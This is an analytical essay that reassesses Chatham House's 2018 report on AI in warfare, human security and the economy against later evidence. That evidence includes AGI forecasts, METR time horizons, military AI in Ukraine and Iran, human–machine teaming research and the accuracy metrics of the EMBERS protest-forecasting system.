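# Chatham House's 2018 report "Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated"

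## The report and what it assumed about AI

Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a London policy institute, published *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, by Cummings, Roff and colleagues, on 14 June 2018. The report covers how artificial intelligence (AI) might change warfare, human security (the safety and basic needs of people, as opposed to the defence of states) and the economy over the following 10 to 15 years. The authors defined AI loosely, as a computer system's ability to perform tasks that normally take human intelligence, and admitted that a house thermostat arguably qualifies.

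### Authors, money and dates

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, wrote the chapter on warfare. Heather Roff, a research fellow in politics at Oxford, wrote on human security, and Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at The Economist, wrote on the economy. Jacob Parakilas, deputy head of the US and the Americas Programme at Chatham House, and Hannah Bryce, formerly assistant head of its International Security Department, wrote the introduction and conclusions. The report is for policymakers, and its recommendations are for governments and international non-governmental organisations. Peer reviewers read some or all of the text before publication. Chatham House takes no positions of its own, so the opinions are those of the five authors.

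An internal research and innovation fund at Chatham House provided the basis of the report's funding. Cummings and Roff also thanked outside sponsors of the research behind their chapters. Cummings's sponsors included the US Army, Air Force and Office of Naval Research, and Roff's included the Canadian government and Google DeepMind. The military funding does not seem to have softened Cummings's criticism, as she was blunt about Air Force in-fighting over drones.

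The report's 2018 date is a little misleading, because Chatham House had already released Cummings's chapter in January 2017 and Roff's in May 2017 as separate papers. Cummings later added a few events, such as the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in March 2018, but her spending figures stop at 2016 and the image-recognition results she relied on date from 2012 and 2014. Both chapters are more fairly read as statements of early 2017, and much of their evidence is older.

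### Three roles for AI

Parakilas and Bryce sorted the uses of AI in international affairs into analytical, predictive and operational roles. In an analytical role, a system sorts information and picks out patterns. In their example, sensors watch for breaches of a nuclear, chemical or biological arms control treaty, and a machine learning system (software that learns from data rather than relying wholly on hand-written rules) analyses the output. The system would not get bored, but it might raise a great many false alarms at first, and human specialists would correct it until its accuracy improved. AI was already doing work of this general kind in 2018, and Parakilas and Bryce expected its eventual effect on politics to be "attenuated rather than transformative".

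A system in a predictive role forecasts events or other people's moves. A government preparing for a complex trade or strategic negotiation, for example, might use one to forecast the other side's positions and tactics. The report expected sharper effects from this role, but later. It also cautioned that the algorithms of the time were not reliably better than human forecasters, and that the opponent in a negotiation may well be using a forecasting system too.

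Operational roles are those in which AI acts in the physical world, such as driverless trucks, crewless ships, and autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The report judged the regulatory, ethical and technical hurdles very high and full deployment unlikely in the near term, though it allowed that such systems could be radical in the long run. An armed force with autonomous systems might at first be only marginally more capable than one without them, with autonomous cyberweapons a possible exception. The report said that replacing truck drivers and ship crews would hardly alter the daily working of diplomacy, but that the lost jobs would probably cause widespread economic and political disruption "in the short to medium term". That timing is hard to reconcile with its view that operational roles would take longest to mature.

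"Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated" expected AI to work alongside a human in every role. It called such a team a "centaur", after the half-man, half-horse of Greek myth. The machine goes through enormous quantities of data, and the human spot-checks the results, corrects them, and puts them into a form that existing institutions can use. The human also keeps responsibility for the decision, which the report considered important because democratic government depends on somebody being accountable. The US military had already tried such teams. Parakilas and Bryce warned that a badly designed interface between human and machine creates a new source of mistakes, where responsibility "can slip through the cracks".

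### The chapters and the recommendations

Cummings argued that truly autonomous weapons were still some distance off because machines reason poorly under uncertainty. She also argued that defence firms were losing expertise in building autonomous systems to commercial firms. Roff argued that AI could help governments, the UN and aid groups foresee, plan for and respond to crises, provided that access was fair and the data protected. Cukier expected AI to create a great deal of wealth and reshape work, but not to make the distribution of wealth more equal or much change the economic balance among nations.

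The report ends with six recommendations, which Cummings and Roff (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs*, a short explainer that Chatham House published the same day, also set out:

- Governments should train and keep their own AI experts, so that expertise does not sit in a few countries, chiefly the US and China, or in a narrow part of the population.
- Companies, foundations and governments should pay for AI with humanitarian aims, since such systems are unlikely to turn a quick profit.
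- Education should give people outside the field an understanding of what AI can and cannot do, and developers a better grasp of ethics and policy.
- Public and private developers should build strong working relationships, above all in defence.
- Policymakers and engineers should draw up clear codes of practice, borrowing from the control of arms and trade where the lessons carry over.
- Developers and regulators should take particular care over the interfaces between humans and machines, and keep reviewing them.

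### Finding something to test

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) says in its accompanying summary that it does not attempt specific predictions about particular technologies, which makes its accuracy awkward to judge. The chapters still contain many projections about what will or will not happen, but a reader who wants to test them has to pick them out of the argument. Some of these projections can be proved wrong sooner than others.

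| Kind of projection | Example | When a verdict is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | Industry estimates of self-driving vehicles by around 2020 are unrealistic | Now |
| Undated | Artificial general intelligence is decades or perhaps centuries away | At once if it arrives early; otherwise not before the horizon ends |
| Conditional | If predictive systems become accurate and trusted, a power gap could open between states with them and states without | Only after the condition holds |

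The report's horizon of 10 to 15 years ends between 2028 and 2033, though some of the economic forecasts that Cukier repeated run to 2035. A prediction that something will not happen within the horizon can be proved wrong at any time but confirmed only at the end. Predictions about the "near term" are easier to check. Nearly ten years have passed since Cummings's chapter first appeared, so her near-term predictions and Roff's can be judged now. We can learn very little about whether a conditional projection was right if its condition has not been met.

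### The premise that AI would stay mundane

The report based all of this on the assumption that AI in 2018, and "very likely for the foreseeable future", was "somewhat mundane". It described minor advances with practical benefits in particular areas, such as translation, and no AI with general application. It expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system able to do any cognitive task that now needs human intelligence, to take decades or perhaps centuries.

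Parakilas and Bryce gave three reasons to think AGI was distant. First, a machine comparable to a human brain would require broad advances in hardware, software and the understanding of cognition. Second, the machines of the day failed in ways that people do not. A program that had sorted thousands of pictures of cats could miss a cat whose face was hidden, and in May 2016 a Tesla in self-driving mode hit the side of a truck because its sensors could not tell the white trailer from the sky. Third, people would resist giving responsibility to machines even if the technology moved faster than expected. This last reason is weaker because it may be true of adoption without being evidence that AGI is technically distant.

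The time horizon is one measure of how far AI has advanced. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then use those times to estimate how long a task a model can complete on half its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models were improving fast at work relevant to AI research and that measuring them was getting harder.

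Even forecasters who follow the field closely have underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in January she had guessed a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, a new model had already reached roughly 12 hours. She did not take that number literally (the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

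METR's time horizons rest mostly on software tasks. These suit AI because a computer can check the answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where success is easy to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of two tests that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a related criticism using data from inside AI companies. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. His figures are a good reason not to assume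 that a benchmark horizon describes ordinary work. But AI has still advanced since 2018, when no single system could have attempted software engineering, evaluation design and the scoring of philosophical arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll about AGI. The respondents were AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. The poll defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047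 for superforecasters, and the experts put the chance of it happening before 2039 at 25%. Multiplying the experts' two percentages gives very roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2039, and a smaller chance within the Chatham House report's horizon.

Based on those numbers, "decades" still looks plausible, but "perhaps centuries" does not. The same panel also underestimated the pace of progress, though. Its median expert expected models to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

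Other forecasters would reject "decades" outright. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main evidence was a METR estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration of the size they now inferred. The change probably reflects both something important they learned and a tendency for their forecasts to swing a lot on a single report.

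Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined well-known predictions going back to the Dartmouth conference of 1956. They found that expert judgment about AI timelines was generally unreliable and that experts were generally overconfident. This is a reason for caution about everyone in this argument, including Parakilas and Bryce, who offered no model or survey to support their judgment of "decades, or perhaps centuries".

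The "mundane" half of the premise is now out of date, and so is the idea that useful AI would stay within identified niches. The timing of AGI is still an open question, and the claim about what AGI would require is partly open too. AI improved at coding and mathematics without anyone first settling what cognition is, but its weakness on judgment tasks may mark the point where that ignorance starts to limit progress. Cukier's chapter holds up better here than the introduction. He suggested that AI's effects might be on a par with electrification, and in 2026 the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave their highest probability to that level of impact by 2040.

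### Would AI inform leaders or replace them?

Parakilas and Bryce thought it "safe to assume" that AI would not replace people at the top level of decision-making. They considered politics, which consists of weighing competing objectives, among the hardest human activities to automate. AI would instead change what leaders know and how fast they have to act.

Albania offers the closest thing to a counterexample. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a software assistant from the state's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement. But the presidential decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running it, and awarding contracts is some way below the level of decision that Parakilas and Bryce had in mind. Because a human is legally answerable for the software, the arrangement is closer to a "centaur", a human and a machine working together,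 than to a machine serving as a minister.

The projection stands, but it is easy to satisfy because it concerns who formally decides. It would hold even if a minister signed whatever an AI system recommended, without the time or knowledge to question it, and so gave up much of the decision. It is also not obvious that better-informed leaders will decide better. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make people in the US better or worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, 58.3% of experts expected improvement. Among the general public, 36.9% expected improvement and 39% expected people to get worse.

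### What the report left out

The report leaves out medicine, public health and law, all of which it says AI might transform. For a study of international politics, its most important omission is disinformation. It notes that public attention was turning to the use of AI in disinformation campaigns and election interference as the work was being finished, and Chatham House promised to follow up on the subject. Propaganda works on the public, so it fits poorly into the report's three roles for AI, which are sorting information for officials, forecasting for them and moving things in the physical world.

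How much this weakens the report depends on how well machines can persuade people, which none of the three main chapters examines. Roff came closest when she remarked that data from billions of connected devices would make information a more powerful tool of persuasion and coercion, but she did not pursue the point.

### Chatham House's later critique of AI policy

Five years later, Chatham House returned to the assumptions behind AI policy in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023). Holland Michel reviewed national AI strategies, bills and technical literature, and identified four beliefs that he thought policymakers held too firmly: that AI is intelligent and has unlimited potential to do what people do, that more data makes AI better, that states are in a race, and that engineers can encode ethics into a system. He objected only to assumptions that had become immune to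 contrary evidence and served a narrow set of interests.

The 2018 report is sceptical about machine intelligence, as Holland Michel is, and calls for engineers and policymakers to write codes of practice together, which fits his view that technical fixes alone will not make AI ethical. Cukier's claims are more open to Holland Michel's criticism. Cukier called AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most industries and makes further inventions possible, and compared it with electricity. Holland Michel traced that comparison to an inflated idea of what AI is. Cukier also attributed the expected lag of Africa and Latin America to a shortage of data and algorithms, which comes close to the second belief on the list.

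Holland Michel's counterpoint on intelligence has also become outdated, and faster than the report did. He wrote in April 2023 that AI had so far imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks, which is hard to reconcile with METR's results. His warning that success in games and other digital settings does not prove that AI will succeed in the physical world, or where safety is at stake, has held up better.

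## Warfare, argued from the limits of machine reasoning

Cummings argues that autonomous weapons were some way off because machines reason well in predictable situations but badly in unpredictable ones. She bases her argument that armed forces would fall behind commercial firms on research spending.

### From sensors to judgment

Cummings began by distinguishing automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows if–then–else rules and, unless something breaks, always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous system uses probabilities to guess the best action from its sensor data, so its behaviour can vary. By this standard, most military drones of the time were automated, including those that could photograph a target and fly home without help.

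The distinction is useful but slightly misplaces the problem. A trained neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) usually gives the same answer to identical inputs, unless its designers add randomness. Its output becomes hard to predict if the input is unlike anything in its training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes this point more precisely, noting that engineers could work out afterwards why older weapons software had caused an accident, but nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will do outside its training conditions.

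In Cummings's account, an autonomous system works in a loop. Its sensors feed a world model, a running picture of its surroundings. Software uses the model to search for the best action, the machine acts, and the sensors pick up what has changed. Good decisions depend on an accurate model and fast updates. A drone can navigate with a simple model built from maps, no-fly zones, radar and GPS. A driverless car also has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. It has to guess because it cannot compute every possibility in time.

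Cummings then ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. She adapted Jens Rasmussen's 1983 scheme, which divided human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and she added expertise at the top.

| Level | What it takes | Example | Prospects for machines in 2018, according to Cummings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Quick, practised responses to feedback | Keeping an aircraft level | Good, given the right sensors |
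| Rules | Following a stored procedure | Using the manual after a fire warning | Good, until no rule fits |
| Knowledge | Forming a plan when the rules do not fit | Ditching an airliner in the Hudson River in 2009 | Out of reach |
| Expertise | Fast judgment and intuition under the greatest uncertainty | Deciding whether to release a weapon | Out of reach |

Cummings's main example compares two attacks. Many countries already had missiles that could hit a fixed target on a military base. Because people choose the target in advance and it doesn't move, the weapon needs only skills and rules. A drone sent to kill one person has to recognise that person from live video and also establish that the weapon will kill nobody else, which may depend on things the camera cannot see, such as who is behind a wall. Cummings thought no drone could do this, and that letting a machine decide whether a specific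 target met the criteria for an attack was "still several years away".

### The image-recognition figures

To show how weak machine vision was, Cummings cited two results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. One algorithm was right 15.8% of the time with about 22,000 categories, and others were right 60–70% of the time with 1,000. Both figures match their sources. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported the 15.8%, on a test where random guessing would score under 0.005%. In *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), the models' first guess was right for about 61–66% of images, and one of their five guesses was right for 83–87%.

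Cummings was wrong about the training data, however. She wrote that both studies needed 10 million labelled images, but Sermanet and colleagues used 1.2 million. Le and colleagues did use 10 million, but these were unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, because they wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces without anyone marking which pictures contained one. The network did learn this to a degree. Its best single unit was 81.7% accurate, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The researchers used labelled pictures later, when they trained the network on the 22,000 categories with half of a set of about 14 million. So one of the studies she cited to show that machines depend on labels is partly evidence that they can learn without them. Her broader point, that people learn from far fewer examples, is still right.

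The results were also old by 2018. Cho, Finkler and colleagues (2017), in *PowerAI DDL*, had reached 33.8% on the 22,000-category version, more than double the figure she gave. A month before the report came out, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, reached 85.4% on 1,000 categories after training a network on billions of Instagram pictures, using the hashtags as rough labels.

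The theory is about unfamiliar situations, so it does not depend much on these numbers, which come from testing on pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. A model can do well on such a test and still fail somewhere new. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

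### Armies did not wait

Cummings's ladder describes what a weapon would need to choose targets well, but not whether armed forces will wait for weapons that can. She worried that some companies and countries would rush, though she thought nation states tended to be more conservative.

The war in Ukraine suggests otherwise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public data from 2019 to 2024 to list AI-enabled weapons, and those already deployed include Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout. The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it. It reportedly has AI targeting, and Russian forces have used it widely. But deploying a weapon doesn't necessarily mean letting it choose its targets, and some munitions switch between requiring human approval and acting alone. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating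 AI into Weapons*, argues that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based.

The verdict also depends on what "autonomous" means. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, arguably fits the report's broader definition, since it picks its targets without meaningful human control, but its simple tracking would count as automated under Cummings's definition. None of the deployed weapons above has been shown to do what her hardest example requires, finding one person and determining that nobody else will die, so I would not call her technical claim refuted. Her forecast about adoption was less accurate, because armies found uses for weapons much lower on the ladder.

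Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a January 2026 memo in which US defence secretary Pete Hegseth called for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI and for using AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". According to Cummings, the US has meanwhile cut its AI testing workforce significantly.

### Maven and the school in Minab

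Maven, Palantir's software platform for helping US commanders find and choose targets, may have been the most consequential military AI of 2026, though it does not fire weapons itself. Hiebert cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within Maven during operations in Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many people were presumably working in parallel.

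One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

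It is too early to say how much AI is to blame. If the intelligence was out of date, Cummings's loop explains part of the failure, since a decision based on old information can be wrong however well the software reasons. The war is harder to reconcile with the report's executive summary, which expected AI in analytical roles to have an "attenuated" effect. Sorting information faster let US forces attack faster, without autonomous weapons.

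### Does a human in the loop help?

Parakilas and Bryce hoped that their "centaurs" would combine the strengths of humans and machines, and recommended designing the interfaces between them carefully. Research from outside the military supports this recommendation more strongly than it supports their hope.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

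*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved deciding, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Teams also tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was.

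Choosing targets is a decision task, so the meta-analysis is discouraging for military human-machine teams, although results from civilian experiments may not apply to trained officers. The meta-analysis doesn't undermine the report's other reason for keeping a human involved, accountability, but that reason is weak if the accountable person has no realistic chance of catching the machine's mistakes. Cummings argues that weapons already move too fast for meaningful human oversight, and that people should instead certify military AI through much tougher testing before use.

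### Military power and cyberweapons

The report's introduction claimed that autonomy would make a military only marginally more capable in the near term, because an autonomous strike aircraft gains endurance and is easier to risk but loses flexibility. It said that swarms of small robots might change more, but that it was premature to call them ready.

Ukraine is a poor test of this claim because both sides have autonomous weapons, so any advantage from them is hard to see in the outcome. The war is at least consistent with the claim, since Hiebert describes Ukraine as a laboratory for robot combat and Russia's attempt to conquer it as a failure. The Iran war is weak evidence about autonomous weapons because Maven advises people, and the US was much stronger anyway.

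Parakilas and Bryce allowed one possible exception: autonomy and machine learning could make cyberweapons far more effective and adaptable. They did not develop the point, but Cummings's theory gives a reason to agree with it. A cyberweapon operates inside software, so it does not have to build a picture of a street from cameras and radar, and it can often check at once whether an action worked. AI has also advanced fastest on software tasks, as METR's time horizons show. Militaries are interested in using AI this way. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes for detecting and responding to cyberattacks. However, those uses are defensive, and the existence of prototypes does not show that power has shifted.

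### Follow the money

Cummings's other argument started from spending on research and development. Between 2014 and 2016, the aerospace and defence sector worldwide spent only about 15% as much as the information and communication sector, and the car industry spent three times as much as defence. Commercial firms were also acquiring talent. Uber took 40 roboticists from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, and General Motors paid more than $1 billion for the driverless-car start-up Cruise in 2016. Cummings expected the best engineers to keep leaving defence, which would then field systems with poor safeguards or too little testing. Militaries might have to lease critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

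The spending figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover whole sectors and do not isolate autonomy. Cummings also offered a rival explanation for slow progress, that pilots and their commanders preferred crewed aircraft. The US Air Force was considering restarting production of the F-22 fighter, which cost $68,362 an hour to fly, instead of buying more drones like the Predator, which cost $3,679 an hour. More research money would not necessarily have changed that preference.

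Still, Cummings's conclusion about leasing was one of the best in the report, and was wrong only about which companies would matter most. Hiebert writes that Anthropic was long the only AI company allowed inside classified US defence networks. OpenAI has since made a deal with the Pentagon, and Elon Musk's xAI is supplying its Grok model.

She did not foresee that a supplier might refuse some uses of its technology. Anthropic would not license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until they could be relied on not to attack civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with military contractors, and gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's models from its systems. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Its head of national security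 said the contract allowed the models to be used only through the cloud, which would keep them out of weapons themselves. That restriction would not rule out a role like Claude's in Maven.

Hiebert reported that legal experts expected the government's case to collapse, but so far it has not. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes how a federal appeals court voted 2–1 in September to leave the designation in place. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

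The report recommended close ties between public and private developers, partly to make critical systems safe and ethical. Such ties now exist in defence, but the dispute shows that they are not enough to make systems safe. Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, thinks the argument over companies' red lines distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) makes things up and copes badly with the novel situations of war. Cummings's view and Anthropic's stated position are fairly close to hers on this point.

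### Driverless cars

Cummings also projected that the average American would probably have a driverless vehicle before soldiers on the battlefield did. That has not happened so far. Robotaxis carry passengers in some American cities, but the average American does not have a driverless car, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle with autonomous navigation, has been used on the battlefield in Ukraine. Cummings says that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote human operators. Neither group has a driverless vehicle by that strict standard.

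Her crash data are more useful as a test of the theory. She sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause:

- In 50%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, possibly after it braked for an obstacle that was not there.
- In 33%, the car handled somebody else's unexpected action badly.
- In 10%, it failed to detect something.
- In 7%, it sensed the scene correctly but planned badly.

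In the best-known case, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, lost track of her when she was under it, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A person would probably have known where she was. Cummings's ladder predicts this kind of failure, because no rule fitted the situation and the car's model of its surroundings was wrong.

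However, these are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they show how the cars fail but not how often. A car that rarely caused a crash would also have a high share of crashes in which someone else ran into it. Cummings goes further and calls any claim that AI drives better than people false, on the grounds that humans assist all the cars. For a pedestrian, it matters more whether the whole system, including remote operators, hurts fewer people than ordinary drivers do, and her percentages don't measure that.

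### To ban or to test

In 2018 Cummings was sceptical of a general ban on autonomous weapons. She pointed out that the software guiding a missile might closely resemble the software guiding a delivery drone, so a ban on one could affect the other. Parakilas and Bryce were more favourable to a ban, and wrote in the conclusions that moving towards one "could be a useful strategy".

Cummings has since called for a narrower prohibition. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should bar generative AI from controlling, guiding or directing any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (fabricated answers). She uses the same ladder of reasoning as in 2018 and still places knowledge and expertise beyond any drone. In 2023, for example, a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The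 drone had no rule for protecting itself, and a communications delay kept its remote crew from intervening.

Much of Cummings's evidence concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model that made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts in one study. Such results are now badly out of date. Her better argument is that a model can be right most of the time and still be unfit for weapons if nobody knows when it will be wrong. One could object that nobody can fully predict a soldier's mistakes either, and she does not say how predictable a machine would have to be.

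Cummings's February 2026 paper on self-driving cars, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, seems to point the other way. In it, she calls banning AI in weapons impractical and asks for physical test ranges and shared testing protocols. This is compatible with her moratorium, which covers only generative AI, and she still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons. But she rejects a general ban because weapons use the same AI as household devices and commercial aircraft. Generative AI has just as many civilian uses, so her reasoning would also count against the moratorium. Banning only the use of AI to control weapons would avoid this problem, both for generative AI and for other kinds.

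Governments have not agreed on either approach. Hiebert reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for more than a decade without result when 128 states began a new round in Geneva in March 2026. The mandate ran out in September, which left a review conference scheduled for November to decide what to do with the draft text. Support for weaker, voluntary commitments has also shrunk. More than 60 countries, including the US, signed a document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the US, China, Russia and Israel did not.

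## Human security, argued from pilot systems

In her chapter of the report, Roff reasoned from existing systems, many of them experimental, whereas Cummings reasoned from a theory of what machines can do. Roff thought it "reasonable to estimate" that AI would in the coming years overcome three constraints on protecting people: not knowing about threats in advance, being unable to plan a response, and lacking the capacity to carry one out.

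The UN's 1994 Human Development Report shaped the idea of human security and gave it seven dimensions: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Personal security alone covers threats from torture and war to traffic accidents. The political scientist Roland Paris objected that it is hard to say what, if anything, the definition excludes. Roff replied that failures to protect people may be due more to the inability of the UN, states and charities to monitor, predict and react to threats than to the definition. This doesn't really answer Paris, because software can forecast a protest or a flood only after somebody has defined one, and the seven dimensions don't indicate which threats to look for first.

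Roff also distinguished data from knowledge. Data are separate facts that have no meaning until somebody puts them in context, which turns them into information and eventually knowledge. She thought machines were good at sorting data and finding patterns but could not reason as people do. One of her examples was a program that searches social media for signs of food poisoning and alerts health inspectors, who can then investigate.

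### What the 94% measured

Roff's main example was EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). She wrote that it forecast key events up to eight days ahead with 94% accuracy, far better than political scientists could.

A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS for IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The contract was worth over $22 million, according to the Discovery Analytics Center's project page, *Network Science*. Five models searched different public sources for signs of unrest. One looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another started with a few words such as "protest" and used Twitter to find related ones, which let it detect Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage. A final stage merged the results into alerts, each with a date, city, group of protesters, reason and probability.

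*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) explains how the alerts were scored. Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, listed protests reported by newspapers in 10 Latin American countries and matched them with the alerts. An alert could count if it named the right country, predicted a date within seven days of the protest, and arrived before a newspaper reported it. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives scores for the second and third years.

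| Measure | Meaning | One month, 2014 paper | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alerts that matched a protest | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Recall | Share of protests that an alert matched | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Quality | Match on date, place, reason and group, out of 4 | 3.11 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Lead time | Mean days from alert to news report | 8.88 | 7.54 | 9.76 |

Roff's figures probably come from month 24, although Colombia's scores in the 2014 paper (0.94 and 7.85 days) would also fit. In both cases the 94% is precision, which doesn't count the protests that EMBERS missed, 35% of the total at month 24. The "eight days" is an average, not a maximum, and it is measured to the newspaper report rather than the protest, so an alert sent after a protest could in principle count as a forecast if newspapers had not yet covered the protest.

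In its developers' tests, EMBERS outperformed a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. It scored about 0.4 points higher on the four-point quality scale, or 1.0 higher if a match also had to be within 300 km. Its advantage was clearest in months of upheaval, and in quiet months the simple model did about as well.

Many of the protests EMBERS forecast had been announced in advance, though. During the Brazilian protests of June 2013, about 68% of its alerts came from the model that looks for announcements. EMBERS forecast how those protests would grow but missed their start. It also missed the scale of a Mexican protest on 1 December 2014, perhaps because it could not recognize the hashtag #1Dmx as a date. Muthiah and colleagues doubted that anyone could forecast the beginnings of something like the rise of Islamic State. Many of the crises that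 Roff wanted to prevent are more like that than like a strike announced in advance.

### Accuracy and rare events

Accuracy is especially misleading when the event is rare. In an invented example, a system watches 1,000 districts for a month, and massacres occur in 10 of them. The system raises 8 correct alarms and 58 false ones, and misses two massacres. It classifies 940 districts correctly, so it is 94% accurate, yet about seven in eight of its alarms are false. Predicting no massacres anywhere would be 99% accurate but would miss all 10.

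Something similar seems to have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025). Researchers asked GPT-4, by then an old model, whether conflict in five countries would escalate, ease, hold steady or be absent in a given month. The model was right 17% of the time for Somalia and 75% for Sudan. Its precision for Sudan, averaged over the four labels, was almost exactly a quarter of its accuracy, which is what a forecaster would get by giving Sudan the same label every month.

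### Roff's second look at EMBERS

In *Uncomfortable Ground Truths*, Roff (2020) was much more critical of EMBERS. The system judged the mood of a text using a list of English words that psychology students at the University of Florida had rated for a course requirement. The developers translated the list into Spanish and Portuguese. The list's religious terms were all Christian, which she thought was a particular problem when EMBERS expanded to the Middle East and North Africa.

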